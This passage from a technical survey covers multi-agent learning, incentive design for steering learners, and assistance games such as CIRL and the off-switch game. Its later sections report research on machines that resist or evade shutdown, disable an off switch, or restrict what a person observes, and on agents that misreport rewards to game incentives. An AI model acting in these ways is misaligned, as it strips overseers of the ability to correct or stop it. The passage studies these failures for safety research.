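In their prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. If we ignore later rounds, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3α and defecting is worth 4, so cooperation is better when α is above one third. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 4α and defecting is worth 1 + α, which gives the same threshold. An agent with α above one third cooperates even with a defector. Against an agent using PPO, a standard learning algorithm, it earned 0.7 per round while its opponent earned 3.7.

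Morri and colleagues therefore add a second, harmful policy, which subtracts the partner's estimated value instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how much less it receives than it would from a cooperative partner. When the total exceeds a threshold, the agent switches to the harmful policy for a fixed number of steps, then tries cooperating again. With this mechanism, the agent and a PPO learner together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, while two PPO learners earned 2.

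The method works for two players and assumes that they want similar things. The researchers tested unequal payoffs, but both players still ranked the outcomes in the same order. If one agent's user wants files shared and the other's wants them kept private, the first agent would swap roles and wrongly count sharing as a benefit to both.

### Rewards that agents pay one another

Agents can also change each other's incentives directly by exchanging rewards. In one method, MATE, agents send tokens of a fixed size to acknowledge good treatment. In another, LIO, agents learn how large a reward to give. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, point out that a reward that works at one scale of payoffs can fail at another. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the MATE token must be at least 1. If every payoff becomes ten times larger, the dilemma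 is unchanged, but the token must be at least 10.

The paper's own method, DRIVE, bases payments on differences in reward. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The first agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. Suppose a defector earns 5 from a victim whose average is 0. The difference is −5, so the defector ends up with 0 and the victim with 5. This exchange reverses the temptation to defect, whatever the scale of the rewards.

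Altmann and colleagues prove that cooperation then becomes the dominant strategy, but their proof assumes repeated exploitation. In general, the defector ends up with the victim's average reward. If the two have cooperated for nine rounds and one defects in the tenth, the victim's average is 2.7. The first betrayal therefore earns the defector 2.7, only slightly less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating.

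In experiments with up to 12 agents, the researchers made rewards grow, shrink, jump or oscillate during training. DRIVE maintained cooperation, with brief dips when the rewards came close to zero, while LIO and MATE deteriorated in most settings. Inequity aversion also did poorly, but this comparison is less informative because the guilt weight was only 0.05. With the payoffs used in the repeated dilemma, guilt deters an agent from exploiting a cooperator only when the weight is above one third.

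DRIVE is meant to compensate victims, but it relies on honest reports. An agent that understates its average by 2 shifts 2 units of reward from its neighbour to itself, so agents can gain by pretending to be victims. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation and suggest random audits as a possible remedy.

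## A planner who steers learning agents

The agents in the previous section influenced one another while playing for their own payoffs. An outside party, such as the operator of a marketplace or a road network, can also try to steer agents as they learn. The learners' policies are again the state, and the planner's actions are now the input.

Much of this research assumes only that the agents are no-regret learners, meaning that their average regret per round falls towards zero as the game goes on. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always taking the single best action, if everyone else had acted the same. Suppose that in the dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent cooperates in all of 100 rounds and its partner cooperates in 50. The agent earned 150 and would have earned 300 by always defecting, so its regret is 150, or 1.5 a round.

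Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) is a common family of such algorithms. The learner keeps a running total, y, of what each action would have earned so far. It then chooses the action probabilities x that maximise

x · y − h(x)

The first term favours actions with high totals. The second, called the regulariser, penalises concentrating on a few actions. With one common choice of h, each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total. In continuous time, the learner then follows the replicator equation.

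### Steering by play alone

Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, ask when one player, the controller, can steer FTRL learners just by choosing its own moves. For a single learner with n actions, they prove that the controller can move it from any mix of actions to any other, provided both mixes give every action some probability, if and only if two conditions hold:

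- Some mix that includes all of the controller's actions gives the learner the same payoff whatever it does.
- The controller's actions can change the differences between the learner's payoffs in n − 1 independent directions.

The first condition ensures that the controller can undo any push it gives. The second is a rank test, like the Kalman condition for the two heated rooms.

Rock-paper-scissors passes both tests. If the controller plays each action a third of the time, the learner is indifferent. When the controller plays rock, the learner's totals for rock, paper and scissors change by 0, 1 and −1, and when it plays paper, they change by −1, 0 and 1. These changes are in two independent directions, which is the number that three actions require. Suppose a learner that uses the exponential rule starts by playing all three actions equally. The controller can bring it to half rock and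 a quarter each of paper and scissors by playing scissors for 0.46 units of time and rock for 0.23.

Changing a single payoff can remove this control. If the learner earns 3 instead of 0 when both play scissors, then rock never earns the learner more than the average of paper and scissors, whatever the controller plays. Rock's total payoff therefore cannot rise faster than the average of the other two totals, so the controller can no longer move the learner from an even mix of the three moves to playing rock half the time.

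The prisoner's dilemma fails the first condition because no mix of the controller's actions makes the learner indifferent. Defecting earns the learner 2 more if the controller cooperates and 1 more if it defects. Under the exponential rule, the controller can slow the decline in the learner's cooperation but can't reverse it. Cooperation falls from 90 to 10 per cent in 2.2 units of time if the controller always cooperates and in 4.4 if it always defects.

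The same is true of every no-regret learner that compares single actions. Each time it cooperates, its regret relative to constant defection grows by at least 1. If its total regret after T rounds is at most 10√T, it cooperates in at most 1 per cent of the first million rounds. This holds even if the controller plays tit for tat, because the regret calculation leaves out how the controller would have reacted to other actions.

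This argument can fail for a learner that remembers past rounds and compares whole policies. In the earlier repeated game with a discount factor of 0.6, grim trigger earned 1 more than constant defection when the opponent played grim trigger, and 1 less when the opponent always defected. If a learner chooses between these two policies for each repeated game, a controller that plays each policy in half the games leaves it indifferent, and both conditions hold. The controller can then steer the learner towards cooperation by playing grim trigger more often.

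Zhang, Du and Dong give conditions that are sufficient, but may not be necessary, for steering several learners. In one example, a controller with three actions, and therefore two free probabilities, steers three learners at once. This works because the third learner's payoffs depend on what the other two are doing, so the order of the controller's moves matters. Similarly, a driver can shift a car sideways by alternating between steering and driving.

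The theorem shows which states the controller can reach, but not how long it takes to reach them or how much of its own payoff the controller may have to give up along the way. The controller also needs to know the learner's payoffs and algorithm.

### Paying agents to change

A planner that can pay the agents has more options. In the dilemma, a payment of 2.1 for cooperating, whatever the other agent does, makes cooperation the dominant action:

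| A's payoff, including the payment | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| A defects | 5 | 1 |

More generally, the payment must exceed 2 when the other agent cooperates and 1 when it defects. A planner with unlimited money can steer the agents, so the interesting question is how little it needs to spend.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) studies planners that can pay agents but not fine them. If the target is already an equilibrium, the average payment can fall toward zero over time. In one version of the stag hunt, two hunters earn 1 each if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter earns 0, and hunting hare always earns 0.5. The game has an equilibrium where both hunt stag and another where both hunt hare, and learners may settle on hare.

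The planner promises each hunter a small bonus α for hunting stag, plus 1 if the other hunts hare. With α = 0.09, hunting stag earns 1.09 whatever the other hunter does, so both learn to do it. The extra 1 insures each hunter against the other hunting hare, so once both hunt stag, the planner pays each of them only 0.09 a round.

A smaller bonus costs the planner less, but agents learn the target more slowly. Each departure from the target adds at least α to an agent's regret, so the share of rounds with departures is at most about ε/α, where ε is proportional to average regret. The planner's average payment is then at most about α + ε/α, and this bound is lowest at α = √ε. If total regret over T rounds grows like √T, both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink like T^(−1/4).

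The bound shrinks slowly, since halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. For two players whose regret after T rounds is at most √T, in a game where the highest payoff is 1, the theorem guarantees an average payment below 0.18 after a million rounds. In experiments on larger games, learners usually reached the exact target in a finite number of rounds.

A fixed total budget, however, is not enough. Players can keep returning to the worse equilibrium with hardly any regret. The planner must pay at least a certain amount each time it makes that equilibrium unattractive, so eventually the money runs out and the players go back.

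### What the planner must observe

In a one-shot game, the planner only needs to see the players' actions. In a game with several moves, a player's strategy also covers situations that never arise, and the planner may not know what the player would have done in them. The planner can then offer insurance only for situations that occur, which may be rare.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues construct a stag hunt with n players in which the useful situation for a given player occurs once in n(n + 1) rounds. To get that player to hunt stag while everyone else hunts hare, without also paying for stag hunting once it is established, the planner must offer at least n/2. With 20 players, the situation occurs once in 420 rounds, and the offer must be at least 10 times the highest payoff in the game. No fixed cap on payments therefore works for every game, but the average payment can still shrink toward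 zero if the cap rises with the number of rounds.

These results cover pure equilibria, where each player takes a definite action in each situation. To steer players to a mixed equilibrium, the planner may also have to give them private advice. With advice, it can reach any Bayes-correlated equilibrium, a scheme of recommendations, like traffic lights, that each player does best to follow as long as the others do.

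| Target | What the planner observes | Payments needed | Bound on the average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium of a one-shot game | Actions | Fixed cap | Shrinks like T^(−1/4) |
| Pure equilibrium of a game with several moves | Full strategies | Fixed cap | Shrinks like T^(−1/4) |
| Pure equilibrium of a game with several moves | Only the moves made | Cap grows like T^(1/8) | Shrinks like T^(−1/8) |
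| Mixed or Bayes-correlated equilibrium | As above | As above, plus advice | As above |

### Payments that never fade

Mutual cooperation in the one-shot dilemma is not an equilibrium, so none of these guarantees apply to it. Advice does not help, because defecting earns more whatever the planner recommends. If both agents cooperate in nearly every round and receive an average payment of q, each earns about 3 + q but would have earned at least 5 by defecting. No-regret learners therefore keep cooperating only if q is at least 2. For two agents, the minimum total is 4 a round, which equals their combined gain from both cooperating instead of both defecting, so a planner that funded the payments from that gain would have nothing left.

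A fine of 2.1 for defecting would give the same incentive and cost nothing once everyone cooperates. But the planner would need the power to fine agents that might prefer to leave.

Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025), in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, find the same need for lasting payments in an investment game. Suppose a lone investor earns 1, while two investors earn 2 each in good times and lose 3 each in bad times. If good and bad times are equally likely, each player loses 0.5 on average when both invest, and a player who stays out earns 0. To keep both players investing, the planner must pay each of them at least 0.5 a round indefinitely. Neither public signals about whether times are good or bad nor fading payments can replace these lasting payments.

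The paper's own scheme makes investing worthwhile even in bad times, which would take a payment above 3 in this example. (The paper prints this condition with the wrong sign, so a payment of zero would satisfy it.) If the target is not an equilibrium, following Qian's advice to change incentives before adding oversight can therefore mean paying permanently.

### Adjusting payments as agents learn

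So far the planner has worked out its payments in advance. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, a paper first released in 2024, let the planner adjust them while the agents learn. Each agent pays a price per unit of its action, and the price moves towards the agent's externality, meaning the effect of a small change in its action on society's total cost, minus the effect on its own cost:

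next price = (1 − β) × price + β × externality

Suppose two agents share a computing cluster and each wants to use 10 units. Using less costs an agent half the square of the shortfall, and congestion costs society a quarter of the square of total use. At a price of p per unit, each agent uses 10 − p, and its externality is half of total use, which is also 10 − p. With β = 0.1, the price rises from 0 to 1, 1.8 and 2.44 and approaches 5. At a price of 5, each agent uses 5 units, and total cost falls from 100 to 50, the lowest possible.

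In this example, the planner needs to know only the cost of congestion. In general, it also needs to know how each agent's own cost changes with its action at the current point, but not how the agent learns.

The method works on two time scales. The planner's step size must shrink faster than the agents', so that the agents have almost settled before the price changes much. For example, in round k the agents' step size could be k^(−0.6) and the planner's k^(−0.9). By round 1,000, the agents' step size is then about eight times the planner's.

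Maheshwari and colleagues prove that when the process stops, the outcome is socially optimal. Their proof assumes that society's cost is strictly convex and that each set of prices leads to exactly one equilibrium. To show that the process does stop there, they need further conditions:

- At fixed prices, the agents' learning must converge to the equilibrium. Learners that circle, like the firm and the inspector, violate this condition.
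- The price adjustment must itself be stable when the agents respond to each price with the equilibrium.
- Prices and actions must stay bounded.

They verify the conditions for a class of network games. For road tolls, they prove convergence only from starting points close enough to the optimum.

A more obvious method, changing prices in whichever direction reduces society's cost, can get stuck. Take two identical roads on which travel time equals the share of drivers using them. If the tolls differ by more than 1, everyone takes the road with the lower toll, and the average trip takes 1 instead of the optimal 0.5. A small change in either toll doesn't affect traffic, so this method leaves the tolls where they are. The externality rule moves the toll on the crowded road towards 1 and the toll on the empty road towards 0 until some drivers switch.

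### Unknown payoffs and strategic agents

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) points out that most earlier work on steering assumes the planner knows the agents' payoffs. Payments can help reveal those payoffs. For example, if an agent whose partner cooperates starts cooperating once the payment for doing so passes 2, it presumably gains 2 by defecting when there is no payment. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) and *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), the planner also estimates agents' private preferences from their responses while setting the incentives.

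In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) settle a question that Zhang, Farina and colleagues left open. Their planner, which doesn't know the agents' payoffs and sees only the moves made, can still find its preferred equilibrium in a game with several moves and steer agents there. Average payments shrink roughly like T^(−1/8), where T is the number of rounds, so halving them takes about 256 times as many rounds.

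The proof assumes that agents keep separate records for each "context", a label that the planner attaches to a round, and have no regret within each context. This lets the planner experiment under one label without affecting behaviour under another. The theorem does not cover an agent that carries lessons from the experiments into later rounds.

Agents may also anticipate how the planner will respond. Suppose an agent that gains 2 by defecting pretends to gain 3. By refusing a payment of 2.1, it loses 0.1 a round, or 1 over ten rounds. If the planner then offers 3.1, a single round at the higher payment makes up the loss. The no-regret assumption does not exclude this, because a one-off loss of 1 is negligible over a long game. A planner can increase the loss from pretending by testing for longer, but this delays the steering. When agents learn to game a reward, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision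 Process?* (2026) describes that reward as a mechanism that is not incentive compatible, meaning that honest behaviour is not the agents' best choice.

Other agents may respond too little to incentives. Several of the language models that Huynh and colleagues tested kept contributing to a common pool even when contributions were wasted. Such an agent has high regret, so the theorems do not predict how it will react to a payment.

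### Finding the best plan and choosing the target

A planner that fully knows the payoffs and the learning algorithm may still be unable to compute the best way to steer. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved this in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* for a player that tries to maximise its own reward against a learner using the exponential rule. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always come close to the best sequence of moves.

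In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extend the result to many other learners and to controllers that can randomize their actions. They build games in which planning well would solve a problem known to be hard: finding a large set of points in a network, no two of which are linked. The shortfall per round stays the same however long the game lasts.

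The result concerns games that grow with the number of rounds, so it does not show that small games like the dilemma are hard. The problem is easy in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because a controller that plays its best reply to the learner's current mix of actions comes within the learner's regret of the best possible total payoff. The result also does not rule out using payments to steer learners towards a known equilibrium, which needs only a simple formula.

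All of these methods take the planner's goal as an input. Maheshwari and colleagues start from a given social cost, and in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) the designer chooses a loss function that scores each equilibrium. The planner need not be benevolent. In one proof by Zhang, Farina and colleagues, the planner wants to minimise the players' total payoff. Zhang, Du and Dong warn that a firm could steer its competitors' pricing algorithms towards prices that are profitable for the firm.

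In the price cartel described earlier, a planner using the externality rule would pay sellers to keep prices high if it counted only their costs, but would charge them if it also counted the customers' costs.

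## The assistance game: inferring what a person wants

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward, but only the person knows its parameters. The machine therefore has to infer its goal from what the person does, whereas a planner needs someone to give it a goal.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the assistance game and named it CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. If a robot watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted the inferred reward as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. In CIRL, the robot's goal is for the person to have the coffee.

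### The elements of the game

The game has two players, a person and a machine, and consists of:

- a set of world states, which both players see
- a set of actions for each player
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and both actions
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, of which only the person sees the true one
- a reward function of the state, both actions and θ, which gives both players the same number
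- a prior, known to both players, which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ
- a discount factor γ

In an example from the paper, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The machine sees this choice and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Because both players receive the same reward, they benefit when the person teaches and the machine learns, without a separate reward for teaching or learning.

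### Reducing two players to one

Finding the best pair of policies is generally hard when two players know different things, because each must reason about everything the other may have seen. General algorithms take doubly exponential time. In CIRL, however, θ is the only private information, which lets Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a problem for a single decision-maker.

The assistance game can be treated as the problem of a single coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the person a rule, such as "make staples if θ is below 0.4, otherwise make paperclips". The person applies the rule to the true θ, and the coordinator sees the resulting action and updates the probability of each θ by Bayes' rule. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model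 of one agent acting under uncertainty about a hidden state. The hidden state is the world state together with θ, so 100 world states and 10 values of θ give 1,000 hidden states. The machine doesn't need to store the history of the game, since some optimal pair of policies depends only on the world state and the machine's current belief about θ.

The reduced problem can still be large. With five actions and ten values of θ, the coordinator chooses among 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, rules at every step. The reduction also assumes that the coordinator can program both players, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is infeasible for people.

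### Why acting as if alone teaches less

Most methods for inferring rewards assume that the person acts as if nobody were learning from them. In the office example, someone with θ = 0.49 who acts this way makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The machine concludes only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person had made one of each, they would have lost 0.02 at the start, but the machine would then have made 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1.

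Over both turns, the staples-only course is worth 92 × (1 − θ) and the mixed course is worth 51. The mixed course is therefore better when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, but a person acting as if alone would choose it only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A demonstrator who acted as if alone went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. When the demonstrator acted to inform, they visited other good spots too, and the robot earned more reward. The robot did best when it assumed a moderately noisy demonstrator, because many reward functions predicted the same path if it assumed perfect choices, and the path carried no information if it assumed random ones.

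### Two goals and one update

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows that a machine can misread a person so badly that the person cannot correct it. For example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. The person wants either a "wide" shape, which needs both new blocks at the side of the stack, or a "tall" shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

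Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for wide, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone acting as if alone would always do this for the wide shape and half the time for the tall one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of wide becomes

0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Putting the first block on top would not have helped, because that rules out the wide shape. In general, if the robot gives the wide shape a prior probability of b, the person's first move can raise it to at most 2b/(1 + b), so a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it if b is below one third. This limit holds even if the robot assumes the person is perfectly rational.

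The limit disappears if the robot assumes that the person anticipates its reaction. For example, a slightly erratic robot that follows the calculation above might respond to a block at the side by still adding another there 40 per cent of the time. After a block on top, it is sure the person wants the tall shape and wrongly adds another on top only 12 per cent of the time. Someone who wants the tall shape then expects 1.76 from starting on top and 1.20 from starting at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape expects −0.24 and 0.80. The best first move is therefore on top for the tall shape and at the side for the wide one, so a robot that reasons this way can infer the goal with certainty from a single block.

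Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal solution when every goal has a distinct best signal and signalling carries no penalty. They leave open what to do when two goals share a signal. To an objection from earlier work that people may not choose their actions to inform the robot, they reply that the robot becomes easier to control whether or not its model of the person is accurate.

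In the example, this control makes the robot less accurate with people who act as if alone. The original robot always builds the tall shape for them and is right 75 per cent of the time. The new robot misreads half of those who want the tall shape and is right only 62.5 per cent of the time. With people who know the convention, the new robot is always right. It is therefore better for users who have learned how it interprets them, and worse for some who have not.

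### The off switch

An assistance game can also give a machine a reason to let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent this, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Only the person knows what the action is worth.

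Suppose the machine believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. A person errs with probability e, either by blocking a good action or by allowing a bad one.

| The machine's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs at rate e | 10 × (1 − e) | −10 × e | 6 − 10e |

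Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 4 more than acting, because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm. With an imperfect judge, deferring is worth 6 − 10e and acting is worth 2, so deferring is better only when e is below 0.4. If asking reduces the payoff by more than 4, acting is better even with a perfect judge.

The threshold of 0.4 equals the machine's own chance of being wrong if it acts, and the two are equal for any action worth +10 or −10 that the machine thinks is probably good. A machine that is 95 per cent sure defers only to people who err less than 5 per cent of the time, and a machine that is certain defers only to a perfect judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

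In their own model of human error, mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. The probability that the person allows an action worth U is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the person wrongly blocks an action worth 1 about 45 per cent of the time, but one worth 10 only about 12 per cent.

Designers cannot simply make the machine as uncertain as possible. In simulations, a machine that was more uncertain than the evidence justified deferred more readily but was less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The result also assumes that the machine can learn about the action's value only from the person. If it could find out another way, it might gain by disabling the switch, investigating and then deciding for itself.

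### From ten goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in small grid worlds with at most about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but only the person sees the plan. Both earn 1 point for each change that brings the building closer to the plan and lose 1 for each change that takes it further away.

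An assistant trained with PPO learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, it was still guessing the person's plan and mostly placed wrong blocks. Because the shared reward also depended on the person's actions, the clearest thing the assistant could learn from it was to stop building. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because it gives the assistant a reason to keep the person from working.

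The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the plan from choosing actions. A neural network uses the history so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It also proposes actions and estimates how well the game will go. A tree search, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations and choose an action. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house, compared with 7 per cent for the best version of PPO.

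Laidlaw and colleagues also compared it with the early stages of training a chatbot. One assistant learned to predict a builder's next action, and another was then fine-tuned to imitate an expert human helper. The table shows results with a simulated person the assistants had to help:

| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
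| None | – | 245 |
| Prediction only | 2.3% | 240 |
| Prediction and fine-tuning | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

There was no comparison with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would have required people to judge single steps such as moving left or up.

Sixteen people then built houses with different helpers. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. The participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were also impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed similar ones.

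This success depended on a good model of the person. Assistants trained with simulated people who built almost optimally did worst when paired with other simulated people. The best simulated people combined planning with imitation of five real players, recorded in 18 sessions. The study shows that a machine can find one goal among an enormous number, but its participants never had to work out what they wanted. The plan was displayed to them, and the researchers had defined the reward as closeness to it.

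### Guarantees for learning together

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find good policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with such a guarantee for a repeated version of the game. In each round, the person sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both then see the reward. Checking every pair of policies is impractical, because even ten preferences and five actions for each player give about 30 billion pairs.

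The algorithms avoid this by treating the assistant's policy as a menu of action-response pairs. Each of the person's actions leads to a fixed response, and the person picks the pair that best suits their current preference. Adding a pair helps less the longer the menu already is. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and efficient methods can reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of their maximum (where e ≈ 2.718).

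Over T rounds, the players earn at least 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round thus shrinks like T^(−1/4), the same rate at which a planner's payments shrink when it steers learners to an equilibrium. Halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the players agree in advance on a code with which the person can announce a new policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every game.

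The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, which real users will not do. The assistant also needs to see the reward after each round, which is unrealistic if the person cannot put a number on how well things went.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) presents a method that does not need this feedback. The learner commits to a policy first, for example by deciding which doors to unlock in a maze, and then watches the route the person takes. If two destinations lie along the same corridor, the learner cannot tell from the route which one the person wants. Unlocking a shortcut to one of them can make the routes differ. In experiments, learners that chose the layout in this way estimated the reward much better than learners that watched a person in a fixed maze. The method still needs a model of how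 well the person chooses a route.

### When the true reward is missing

The off-switch argument assumes that the machine assigns some probability to being wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error removes this uncertainty. A risky option is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe option is worth 1. A working machine follows the person's orders because they reveal θ. But one machine in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ. It calculates that the risky option is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so no order can make it choose the safe option or shut down.

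When θ is 1, the faulty machine loses 50. This happens in 5 per cent of cases and lowers the average result to −1.05, even if the person always gives the best orders. A prior that assigns zero probability to θ = 1 would cause the same failure, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

One remedy is to build in a shutdown command that the machine must obey. The person can then order the safe option and shut down any machine that ignores the order, which yields an average of 0.9. However, a faulty machine will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can. Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown is also hard to get right. If the reward is too large, working machines shut down as well. If it exactly matches what the machine would lose, any small advantage from avoiding the command is enough to make the machine avoid it.

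Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct. Carey differs from them in doubting that designers can avoid building one, since no machine can reason about every possible reward function and the necessary shortcuts will contain mistakes. He argues for research on machines that still shut down as long as one small, verified component works.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

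Even with the right set of rewards, a machine can infer the wrong preferences if its model of how people choose is wrong. If a smoker wants to quit but still smokes nine days out of ten, a machine that treats lapses as random noise will infer that the smoker prefers smoking, and more observations will only make it more confident. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far real behaviour can depart from each of the standard models of choice before the inferred reward becomes faulty. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) instead examines when the inferred reward is guaranteed to stay within a given distance of the true one.

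A natural solution is to learn the person's reward and their way of choosing at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine both. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

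- The person prefers tea and chooses well.
- The person prefers coffee and always chooses the worse option.
- The person has no preference and picks tea by habit.

Each explanation can be extended to cover everything the person would do in any situation, so further observation cannot distinguish between them. The proof is that, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the observed behaviour.

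When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help us infer what a person wants. Given a full description of someone's behaviour, it takes only a few more words to add "and this person wants to do exactly that" or "and this person wants nothing". Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so we cannot even use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposite. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This last claim is a conjecture supported by argument.

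People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions, such as what counts as a mistake, that do not come from observing behaviour. They propose giving machines a few of these "normative assumptions" and letting them learn the rest from data.

The assistance game avoids the problem by assuming a model of how the person chooses, so everything the machine infers depends on that model. In the off-switch example, a machine that believed the person always chose the worse option would treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that the action was good.

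### When each side sees only part of the world

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

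| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the assistant runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

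If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision and they would average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if it can pass on everything it sees. But giving the person more information, or allowing only limited communication, sometimes makes it optimal for the assistant to defer less often.

A helpful assistant may have reasons to restrict what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) identifies three: to signal something only the assistant knows, to learn the person's preferences by watching them choose with less information, and to simplify a decision for someone who makes more mistakes when given all the facts. The second reason disappears if the person can tell the assistant their preferences. The reduction to a manageable POMDP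 also fails in these games because θ is no longer the only private information, so finding the best policies is again as hard as in the general two-player problem.

### A reward that stays fixed

The original definition gives the person a θ that never changes, so it leaves out values that drift or are shaped by the assistant, which Tomašev and colleagues model. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences differ from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. Their guarantee covers someone who wants soup in winter and salad in summer, but not someone who comes to want salad because the assistant keeps serving it. They prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well when preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

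## Several people with different values, several machines

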